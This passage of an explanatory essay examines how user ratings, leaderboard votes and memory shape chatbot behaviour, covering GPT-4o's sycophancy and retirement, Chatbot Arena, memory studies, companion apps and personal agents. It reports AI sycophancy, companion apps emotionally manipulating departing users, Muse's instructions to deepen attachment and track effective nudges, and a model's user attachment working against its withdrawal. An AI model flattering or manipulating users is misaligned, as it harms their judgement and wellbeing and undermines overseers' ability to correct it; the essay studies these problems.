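
Schechner and colleagues report that OpenAI also changed how it trained later models so that user feedback would not have too much influence. The company kept using that feedback, and in a December 2025 memo to staff, Altman called for improving ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". By then he believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on user feedback, which had produced what one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump in daily use.

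### Harm to users and the lawsuits

The April version was live for only a few days, but the March version that replaced it remained the default until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. It is hard to tell how many of these people would have become ill anyway. OpenAI and others consider the chatbot's causal role unsettled.

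Users and their families have sued OpenAI. In early 2026, a California judge consolidated 13 of these lawsuits, according to To Vima. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the suits that the attorneys general of eight US states filed on 14 October 2026. The states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. They also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent.

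The states would have to prove this intention, but training on users' approval can produce a flattering model that nobody at the company wanted.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) traces how OpenAI managed the model from release to retirement.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | Released GPT-4o |
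| 7 August 2025 | Made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o, then brought it back within days |
| September 2025 | Confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had chosen |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2026 | Retired it from ChatGPT |
| 17 February 2026 | Stopped offering developers the version that had matched ChatGPT's, while older versions remained |

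OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable", and many users found it cold. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post, which received 10,000 upvotes, in which a user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Altman said people's attachment to particular models "feels different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology, according to ITPro's *OpenAI thought it hit a home run with GPT-5*. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers.

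*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o over nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, for example as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. About 6% did both. Many people also resented losing a choice they had paid for.

The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who campaign under a hashtag are unlikely to be typical users. Lai also cautions that people may exaggerate their grief in public. Wu collected 61,846 posts over a longer period and likewise found that users valued the relationship, but also that they doubted the replacements were adequate and objected to how OpenAI had made its decisions.

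When OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement of GPT-4o, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. To Vima points out that this could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Officials said in internal meetings that they were also retiring the model because they found it difficult to contain its potential for harm. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that more than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement or related decisions, and that some users tried to build their own versions of the model.

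### Can attached users keep a model in service?

The protests in August 2025 kept GPT-4o available for another six months. To the extent that users protested out of attachment to the model, this was selection by relationship. OpenAI said it brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. These reasons fit the mixture of motives that Lai found.

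An A/B test gives about the same weight to a user who would be heartbroken to lose a model as to one who slightly prefers it. In a protest, the heartbroken user is far more likely to speak up, so a model could survive because a small group is deeply attached to it, even if most people are indifferent.

A company is more likely to keep a model that people would miss, whatever the reason, so users' attachment to GPT-4o could help keep it available without any planning by the model. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), one researcher regarded this attachment as a safety concern, because a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. In a social media post that Wu quotes, a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped that it would die soon.

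Users who were attached to GPT-4o delayed its retirement but could not prevent it. They may have had a more lasting influence on its successors, which may have kept some of the traits they valued. OpenAI said that their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users more control over warmth and enthusiasm, and that these improvements were part of the reason it could retire GPT-4o.

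Using only outside raters in training would not have removed this kind of selection, because users could still have grown fond of the resulting model and campaigned to keep it. A company could ignore users' attachment when choosing which models to retire, but that might hurt people who rely on them. One user told reporters that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide, and he cried when he learned that OpenAI planned to withdraw it.

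## Public voting sites where the person chatting is the judge

Visitors to the public voting site Chatbot Arena judge the models they are chatting with, so the site does not separate raters from users. It began in 2023 as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, later took the name LMArena, and is now a company called Arena. Unlike the users who campaigned for GPT-4o, who knew which model they were defending, visitors learn the models' names only after voting. The hidden names and short chats leave a model little chance to build a relationship with them.

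### From votes to a ranking

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site where a visitor types any prompt and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor votes for one of them, declares a tie or marks both as bad. Anyone who can't decide may keep chatting with both models until one seems better.

The site turns these votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, the formula behind the reward model's loss. Here each chat model gets one rating, R, that covers all its answers. On the scale that Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, use to analyse the site's votes, the formula is

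P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Suppose model A gets 64% of the votes against B, and B gets 64% against C. Each result corresponds to a rating gap of about 100 points, so A leads C by 200 points and should beat it 76% of the time, even if the site has never paired them. The site picks the ratings that best fit all the votes.

By mid-2026, Arena had collected more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations and had more than ten million monthly visitors, according to its chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. AI companies and other businesses also pay Arena to evaluate models. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year.

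### Why most votes can't reward a relationship

A model on the site can influence a visitor only until the next vote. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the same two models answer follow-up questions until the visitor votes, and then the site draws new ones. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the visitor knows the models' names don't count towards the ranking.

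Most visitors vote after a single exchange. Chen and colleagues studied a sample of 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, and only about 14% came after a conversation of several turns. Chiang and colleagues counted an average of 1.3 turns per conversation in early 2024, compared with 2.3 in Anthropic's crowdworker data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the share of longer chats was growing, so they may have become more common since then.

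One vote seems to have little effect on the next. Chen and colleagues checked whether people judged a pair of models more harshly when their previous comparison had included a strong model, and found almost no difference.

Someone who talks to one assistant every day outside the site may still recognise its manner and vote for it out of affection. Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or company by name, but that doesn't stop voters from recognising a model by its tone. How often people vote this way is unknown.

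### What changes in a longer chat

When Anthropic's crowdworkers compared two models, both continued from the same conversation, so goodwill from earlier turns could cancel out. On Chatbot Arena, each model has its own conversation with the visitor. The first public release of votes, from LMSYS (2023), the research group then running the site, contained two full conversations for every vote. If model A makes a charming remark in its second reply, the visitor knows which model made it and may still favour A three turns later. A better mood may make the visitor kinder to both models, but fondness for A helps only A. The vote also covers the whole chat, so the early remark gets credit for its later effects.

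In a hypothetical example, two models write equally good answers, but one also makes visitors fond of it in longer chats, which adds 0.5 to its score in the Bradley–Terry formula. It then wins σ(0.5), or 62%, of the votes in those chats, a lead of about 87 rating points. If longer chats account for 14% of all votes and the model has no advantage in the rest, it wins 51.7% overall and leads by about 12 points.

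This incentive would grow if people had longer conversations on the site. Arena launched an Agent Mode for long tasks in 2026, and a month later Angelopoulos reported more than five million turns a month, growing by 10% a week. Votes matter less in Agent Mode, because Arena also measures whether agents complete their tasks and how often they make things up.

### What wins votes

Visitors to public voting sites have little chance to form a relationship with a model, so its influence on them comes mostly through the content of its answers. Chiang and colleagues found that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters, which suggests that someone outside the chat can see most of what wins a vote. But visitors and outside readers can share weaknesses in how they judge answers.

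One likely weakness of these sites is that voters favor long and elaborate answers. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar site where people submit their own data and compare two complete analyses. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes. Analyses that took longer to run and contained more figures and tables were more likely to win, even after the researchers accounted for which models had produced them. Three AI judges then voted on 500 of the same pairs. People chose the report with more figures 13.0% more often than the AI judges did on average, and the one with more pages 11.3% more often. The AI judges put more weight on validation and on whether the numbers were consistent. A report with more charts may be more useful, so these preferences aren't necessarily mistakes.

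Arena tries to remove such effects from its ranking with a method it calls style control, which adds measurable features of an answer, such as length and formatting, to the Bradley–Terry model. In simplified form,

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γd)

where s is a model's strength apart from style, d measures how much longer or more heavily formatted A's answer is, and γ is the average effect of that difference, estimated from all the votes. If A wins 60% of its votes against B and γd is 0.4, then style accounts for the whole lead, because σ(0.4) is 0.60. The corrected ranking would place the two models level.

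Longer answers often win because they contain more, and the correction doesn't distinguish useful length from padding. It also adjusts only for features that someone has decided to measure. Arena noticed that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones, and introduced a "sentiment control" to test whether this was helping their rankings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Arena voters strongly favoured agreement with a visitor's mistaken moral opinion, which neither control is designed to correct for.

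Arena has also begun to rank models by something other than votes. Yang (2026) reports in a Chinese news article, *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资*, that a new alignment category counts how often models do things nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or claim to have finished tasks they haven't. Voters can easily miss all of these failures.

### The Llama 4 version that the public couldn't use

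In early April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the leaderboard. This confused users, who thought it was worse than some models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the model may have ranked so high because Meta had entered a version that was "optimized for conversationality" and slightly different from the one it had released.

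Voters didn't know whose model they were judging, so Meta's reputation can't explain the high score. A version tuned for conversation might have scored well because voters liked its manner, though it might also have given better answers. Arena replied that it had helped Meta with testing before release, as it had helped many other developers.

Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires a developer who wants a score published before a model's general release to confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it is retested. This protects people who choose a model by its rank, but a company can still release a model tuned to win votes.

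### Choosing the version that voters like best

Meta had tested many versions before settling on one. Singh and colleagues examined two million comparisons involving 243 models and counted 27 unnamed Meta versions on the main site in the month before the Llama 4 release, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site. Developers could see each version's score and publish only the score of the model they released.

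Picking the highest of several scores exaggerates a model's quality, because the highest score usually reflects luck as well as quality. To show this, Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

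Arena disputed much of this. It pointed out that the margins of error on the identical copies' scores overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. It also objected that the researchers' simulated gains of 50 points or more from private testing depended on a spread between versions that they had chosen arbitrarily. Arena calculated that a developer who tests 50 versions with 3,000 votes each gains about 11 points from luck, which disappear as new votes come in. It said any developer could test several versions, and promised to label some scores as provisional until enough votes had arrived after release. The 2026 policy applies such a label to every model that was tested anonymously before release.

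New votes correct scores that were high by luck, but they don't remove real differences in how much voters like each version. Suppose that 27 versions differ in their true appeal to voters with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the scores are accurate, the best version will typically be about 20 points above the average, and it will keep that lead however many people vote. Arena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Whether it is a benefit depends on why voters prefer that version. If the versions are equally accurate but one flatters users more, the site may help the company choose the more flattering one.

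Arena had first replied that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison objected that this skipped over the paper's most interesting point, that choosing among dozens of hidden scores encourages companies to game the ranking. Arena promotes the same practice in its *FAQ*, telling visitors that their feedback can influence "which models move forward".

Selecting models by users' votes can reward charm in longer chats and style in short ones, though style matters more given the site's mix of conversations.

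### Votes as training data

Votes can also change a model's weights if developers train on them. In 2023, LMSYS released 33,000 conversations with the visitors' votes. The following March, LMSYS (2024) promised to publish 20% of its vote data periodically and offered early access to developers "who wish to improve their models". Arena (2025) released another 140,000 conversations, collected between April and July of that year. Arena tells visitors in *How It Works* that it shares some of their feedback with developers.

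A developer can train a reward model on these votes, as Wen and colleagues did in the experiment where people became more likely to approve wrong answers. The model in training took no part in the recorded chats, so it can't have influenced the voters. But in a longer chat the two models' conversations differ, so a developer who uses that vote has to compare whole conversations. A reward model could then learn that an early compliment helps win the final vote. If the developer trained the chat model over many turns with that reward model, the training would reward early compliments.

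Singh and colleagues tested a simpler use of the data by fine-tuning three copies of a Cohere model on example answers, changing only the share that came from Arena conversations. They used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. They also tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

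| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge fell slightly. Arena replied that a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge doesn't represent its live site, where people vote. The copies also learned by imitating answers, so the experiment shows more about the benefit of training on the kind of question the site gets than about the effect of rewarding a model for votes.

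Some of that value may come from repeated questions. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Arena counts about 70% of each month's prompts as new and argues that no developer can prepare for those. Large companies see far more of the prompts than small ones because they have more models on the site and the site shows those models more often. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received about 20% of all the data and Google 19%. They thought companies were probably using the data to improve their scores, but didn't observe any company doing so.

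### Voters have become harder to please

Training data from the site also depends on when people voted. Chen and colleagues tracked votes on pairs of unchanged models, such as dated versions that OpenAI and Anthropic had promised not to change. For the same pair, the share of votes marking both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month from May 2023 to August 2024. In 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, the share rose for every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

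Votes from the same network address, the data's closest proxy for a voter's identity, became harsher by 1.90 points a month, so the rise did not come only from a change in who was voting. Newcomers in 2024 were also stricter in their first vote than newcomers in 2023. Harder prompts did not explain the trend either, as far as the researchers could measure difficulty. The researchers think voters' standards rose as they got used to better models, though voters may also have started reading more closely.

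Among votes that picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month.

This is evidence from real users that a change in the judges can distort absolute verdicts while leaving comparisons almost unchanged, much as a judge's goodwill toward both replies cancels out. A developer who pools several years of thumbs ratings may therefore be mixing different standards, and an answer that earned a thumbs-up in 2023 might not earn one a year later. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged models in the comparisons to measure the drift. When they estimated it from other models' votes and subtracted it, the average monthly rise for 18 frequently judged models fell from 1.40 points to 0.19. The correction works because the drift affected nearly all the models alike. It would miss a user's attachment to one assistant, which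 would not show up in the votes on other models.

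## How memory and lasting assistants bring the relationship back

A personal assistant, unlike the models on Arena, may serve the same person for months and keep notes about them. If that person's reactions shape its training, the assistant has the time and information to build a relationship that raises its ratings.

### When a relationship pays

How much a model can gain from a relationship depends on three conditions:

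- The user is the judge, so the user's feelings can affect the reward.
- The model knows something about the user, so it can tailor its replies and refer to earlier conversations.
- Credit reaches earlier behaviour, so a remark today can earn reward from the user's reaction next week.

If the user isn't the rater, the other two conditions hardly matter, unless the rater sees the user's thanks in the transcript. Information about the user helps the model but isn't essential, because people can remember an assistant that keeps no memory of them and may grow fond of it anyway. But without information about its users, a model has to use the same approach to charm all of them.

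| Source of reward or selection | User is the judge | Model knows its judge | Credit reaches earlier sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside rater | No | No | No |
| Thumbs signal without memory | Yes | Only from the current chat | No |
| Thumbs signal with memory | Yes | Yes | No |
| Return visits | Yes, by coming back | Yes, if the assistant has memory | Yes |

The first three rows assume that the developer rewards each reply separately.

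### One user over three sessions

Suppose a user asks an assistant for help with job applications on three evenings and scores each session from 0 to 10. A plain version of the assistant only gives advice. A personal version spends part of the first evening asking about the user's family, learns that the user's father is about to have an operation, and asks on the third evening how it went. The user is touched and adds two points to that session's score.

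| Session | What the personal version does differently | Plain version's score | Personal version's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks about the family and gives less advice | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| 2 | Nothing | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | Asks about the operation | 7 | 9 | +2 |
| Total | | 21 | 22 | +1 |

Training that rewards each reply separately discourages the questions in the first session, because they lowered the score by a point and brought no reward at the time, but it encourages the remark in the third. The model therefore learns to use personal details it already has, but not to seek more. This protection is incomplete. The same weights produce all the replies, so a model rewarded for personal remarks in late sessions may start making them in early ones.

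Now suppose the developer also gives each session credit for later scores, multiplied by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every session in between. The personal questions in the first session then change its credit by

−1 + 0 × γ + 2 × γ²

This is positive when γ is above about 0.71. Rewarding each reply separately is the same as setting γ to 0.

A measure based on return visits needs no such factor. If 75% of the personal version's users come back the following week and only 60% of the plain version's do, an A/B test favours everything the personal version did, including the questions on the first evening. Nobody has to work out which remark brought people back. OpenAI looked at a figure of this kind when it chose the GPT-4o version it later withdrew.

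Crediting earlier conversations for what users do later also has a benefit, because it can capture failures that users discover only after giving a rating. A user who gave a thumbs-up when the assistant said it had booked a hotel may stop using it after arriving to find no booking. That lowers the return figure, but the thumbs-up stays in the data.

### How notes about the judge get into the prompt

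*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes how chat models usually "remember" users. After a conversation, a language model extracts short notes from it, such as the user's job or opinions. When the user returns, the system retrieves the notes that seem relevant and inserts them into the prompt. The chat model's weights don't change, but it now draws its reply y from π(y | x, m) instead of π(y | x), where x is the user's message and m is the retrieved notes.

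InstructGPT's prompts contained nothing about the contractor who would rank the reply. When an assistant has memory and a thumbs button, its memory describes the person who is about to rate the reply. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a model could use a few lines of notes to identify gameable users, who made up 2% of the total.

Users don't necessarily write or approve these notes. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Dreaming, a new version of ChatGPT's memory system that revises its notes over time to keep them relevant (Gangwar, 2026, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*). According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Memory Dreaming Update* (2026), the system automatically combines information from past chats, and deleting a chat does not delete the memories derived from it.

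### Memory can make models more agreeable

In spring 2025, OpenAI had only scattered evidence that memory worsens sycophancy, but two later experiments measured the effect.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American college students use a chatbot in place of their usual one for two weeks, during which they sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, which had judged the person asking to be in the wrong in every case. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full chat history, or with a short profile drawn from that history and an instruction to personalise. An AI grader counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

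| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full chats (points) | Change with profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect on sycophancy than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise mattered more than anything the model learned about the student. Some of the effect was unrelated to the student, since Llama's sycophancy rose by 15 points and Gemini's by nine when the researchers filled the context with unrelated conversations from a public dataset.

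The results of the second part of the experiment depended more on how much information the models had about the students. Students rated how closely explanations of ten political topics matched their own views. Including a student's chats in the context made no difference on average. But where a model could accurately infer a student's politics, its explanations moved towards the student's views by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. So a model can tailor its opinions only as well as it can infer its reader's, and most of these students had revealed less about their politics than about their personality.

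Bensal and colleagues, who work at the AI company Writer, tested commercial memory systems. They generated conversations in which a simulated user expresses a mistaken belief, then asked a model a multiple-choice question on the same subject. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's mistaken answer. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
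|---|---|---|
| The earlier conversation in full | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

On the moral dilemmas, Mem0 supplied only 47 tokens of notes on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0.

Much of the damage happened when the system extracted its notes, because it kept the user's beliefs and dropped the assistant's replies. With Mem0, the rate on moral dilemmas was about the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or argued against it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% when the user had also admitted the mistake. Zep's notes kept more of the assistant's replies, and its rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% when the assistant had objected.

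The same systems also helped when the user was right. If a model had first answered a moral question wrongly and the notes contained the user's correct belief, the model switched to the correct answer in 72–87% of cases. This looks more like following whatever the notes contain than adjusting answers to please the user.

The students' profiles had little effect on GPT-5.1's answers, while notes about moral beliefs often shifted the newer GPT-5.2's answers toward the user's view. This may be because the students' profiles had no direct bearing on the conflicts, whereas Bensal and colleagues' notes recorded the user's opinion on almost the same question the model was asked.

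Neither experiment trained a model on ratings. They show that notes about the user can make a model more agreeable, which is a fault in itself. Whether training would strengthen this tendency depends on whether users reward it.

### Users rate an agreeable assistant more highly

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version was instructed to treat the participant's actions as justified, and the other to treat them as unjustified. In the other experiment, 804 people read about a conflict, imagined being the person at fault, and read a reply that either took that person's side or didn't.

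| Effect of the sycophantic reply | Imagined conflict | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Stated likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

The last two rows describe harm to users and the people around them, which would be just as real if the model had learned its flattery from outside raters or from its pretraining text. The first four rows are evidence about incentives. A developer who trained on these ratings would reward the sycophantic version. So would a developer who chose between versions by return visits, if people returned as they said they would.

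The live chat probably overstates the incentive somewhat, because it compared an assistant that took the user's side with one that criticised the user. A balanced assistant that sympathised with the user while pointing out the other person's side might have scored better than either. The version of the work Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

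On quality, people who had never spoken to the model preferred the sycophantic reply by the same 9% as people discussing their own lives. They had only imagined being in the user's position, as developers often ask raters to do. The preference for flattery therefore doesn't seem to require a relationship, which should also worry anyone who relies on outside raters.

A relationship could begin with trust. If people rate an assistant's answers more generously once they trust it, flattery that builds trust in March will raise ratings in April. Cheng and colleagues measured trust after a single conversation, so they couldn't observe this effect. However, they found that participants described the sycophantic assistant as "objective" and "fair" about as often as the critical one, which suggests that people may not notice why they have come to trust it.

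### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps sell a relationship with a chatbot. Several also earn money from advertising, so their companies profit directly when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations with each of six apps. After four exchanges, the simulated user said goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply.

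| App | Goodbyes answered with emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five was 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies made the user feel guilty, hinted at something interesting the user would miss, or described the character physically holding the user back.

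A further experiment tested whether this works. Researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and people could then stay or leave. Those who got the friendly farewell sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.60 more and stayed for 98 seconds. All five manipulative messages kept people longer than the friendly farewell did.

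The hint kept people talking by making them curious, and anger led people to write more after every tactic. Enjoyment was not the reason they stayed. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave.

The manipulative replies look like an improvement if a company measures minutes or messages. But in another experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it. A company that counted return visits might therefore discourage tactics that a company counting minutes would reward. These were stated intentions, though, from people with no long attachment to the companion.

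The audit shows that the apps behave this way, but not that training is the cause. De Freitas and colleagues started each conversation with a new account, a fresh chat or a different character, so the apps could not have been using stored information about a particular user. The behaviour might come from training on engagement, from the developer's instructions, from clingy characters that users had written, or from romantic fiction in the pretraining text. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did it, which fits the idea that commercial incentives matter. But it is only one app, and it differs from the others in purpose as well as business model.

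### Muse and Dots

The newest assistants combine long memory with access to much of a person's life. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 as a personal agent for adults, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Users can connect it to their email and Instagram, and it handles chores such as grocery shopping and cancelling subscriptions.

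TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analysed Muse's internal instructions, which are in files that users can open. Every hour, Muse updates its notes on the user and on people the user has mentioned, including disputes and alliances among them. It also tries to infer goals the user hasn't stated. The instructions tell it to "strengthen your relationship" with the user by adapting how it talks and picking up inside jokes and memorable phrases. They also tell it that it is "not a chatbot" and is "becoming someone". A Meta spokesperson did not dispute the findings and said Muse remembers what matters to people so it can be helpful.

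In the job application example, per-reply training did not reward the model for asking about the user's family. Muse's instructions make it collect such details anyway, so it would already have the information it needed when the third session began.

Muse also records what works on each person. Its instructions include the example "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." The assistant can learn from a user's reactions without any change to its weights, by trying something, noting how the user responded and doing more of what succeeded. Rater separation applies to the judgements that train or select a model, so it would not prevent learning that happens entirely through the notes.

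The loop may extend beyond one user. According to the instructions, Muse agents "teach each other through shared lessons", after removing names and other identifying details. Meta told TIME that it uses these lessons to improve the product and doesn't pass them directly from one user's agent to another's. Meta also says it keeps the data out of its advertising system. Improving the product could mean rewriting Muse's instructions or training its model, which would create different incentives. If Meta trained the model on lessons about which nudges succeed, users' reactions would become part of the training signal even if nobody clicked a thumbs button.

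Removing names protects people's privacy but doesn't solve this problem, because a lesson about the best time to nudge someone is just as useful without a name. OpenAI tries to remove personal identifiers from its training data wherever possible, according to its *Consumer Privacy*, but the same problem remains.

OpenAI released its own personal agents, Dots, on 29 September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems among their tasks. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that users can set and a separate check before an agent acts. These safeguards can stop an unwanted purchase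 but are less suited to catching a gradual change in how an agent talks to someone.

Many of these agents' tasks have results that a program or the user can check, such as whether a meeting is in the calendar. A developer can reward those results directly, which leaves less room for the user's affection to raise the score. The incentive to win that affection is stronger when the agent gives advice, provides company, or decides for itself when to contact the user.

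OpenAI tells individual users that they can decide whether it trains on their data and that they can delete their saved memories. The default matters because many people never change it. According to an OpenAI help page quoted in *The great personal data training pipeline* (Wall, 2026), the company "may use your content to train our models" for individual users, but doesn't train on business customers' data by default. Anthropic trains on consumer chats when the user's setting allows it. A person who opts out stops supplying training data but still talks to a model that other users' data may have shaped.

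### Personalising without rewarding attachment

People have good reasons to want an assistant that knows them. They don't have to explain their allergies or their job every time, and the notes can help correct the model when it is wrong, as Bensal and colleagues found. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier work, which showed that talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness, largely because people feel heard. An assistant that treated everyone as a stranger would lose some of these benefits. Jain and colleagues say that personalisation doesn't have to mean mirroring the user, and GPT 5.1's results suggest that a model can have a profile of someone without becoming more agreeable.

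Some remedies are simple. Bensal and colleagues reduced sycophancy by including the assistant's side of the conversation when extracting notes, and by storing a summary of the discussion instead of isolated statements. These changes didn't make the system worse at recalling facts. Jain and colleagues recommend testing models with real users' context, because tests without it can badly underestimate sycophancy. They also suggest models may be able to detect when they are mirroring someone, which could trigger a correction in tasks where mirroring is unwelcome.

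These measures change the model's behaviour but not the reward. Cheng and colleagues want developers to stop optimising for users' momentary preferences and consider longer-term benefits and social outcomes. That would help if developers measured outcomes such as whether a user had reconciled with a friend, but not if they measured only long-term satisfaction, which attachment to the model can also raise.

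A developer could also keep the memory and break one of the three conditions. It could train only on ratings of replies that the model wrote without notes, so that training never taught the model to use notes to win approval. But the model would also get no practice at using notes well. Alternatively, the developer could credit each reply separately and ignore return visits when choosing between model versions, but it would then miss harms that appear only later.

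Or it could keep outside raters and show them the notes so they could judge whether a reply suited this particular person. These raters would have no bond with the assistant, which would have no information about them. But they would have to read the user's private notes, which for an assistant like Muse include the disputes and alliances of people who never signed up for it.

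## Whether the economics of feedback data will make users the judges

Outside raters cost money, while users react to replies for free. Even so, spending on paid judgement is still growing, and companies that train on users' reactions have run into problems with that data. If price alone decided who judges, users would probably have replaced paid raters by now.

### What a judgement costs

Google's general raters in the United States earned $16 to $21 an hour through the contractor GlobalLogic, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. One rater had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per task, and her time limit was cut from 30 minutes to 15, according to a Guardian report reposted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). At four tasks an hour, each judgement costs $4.00 to $5.25 in wages. Google said such ratings help it measure its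 systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models", so it may use them to choose between models and not to train them.

Experts cost much more. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). On 4 December 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card*, a live survey by the job site AITraining.jobs, covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. Among roles open to US residents, the median was $90 in mathematics and science. In law, medicine and finance, the median ranged from $24 on one platform to $300 on another.

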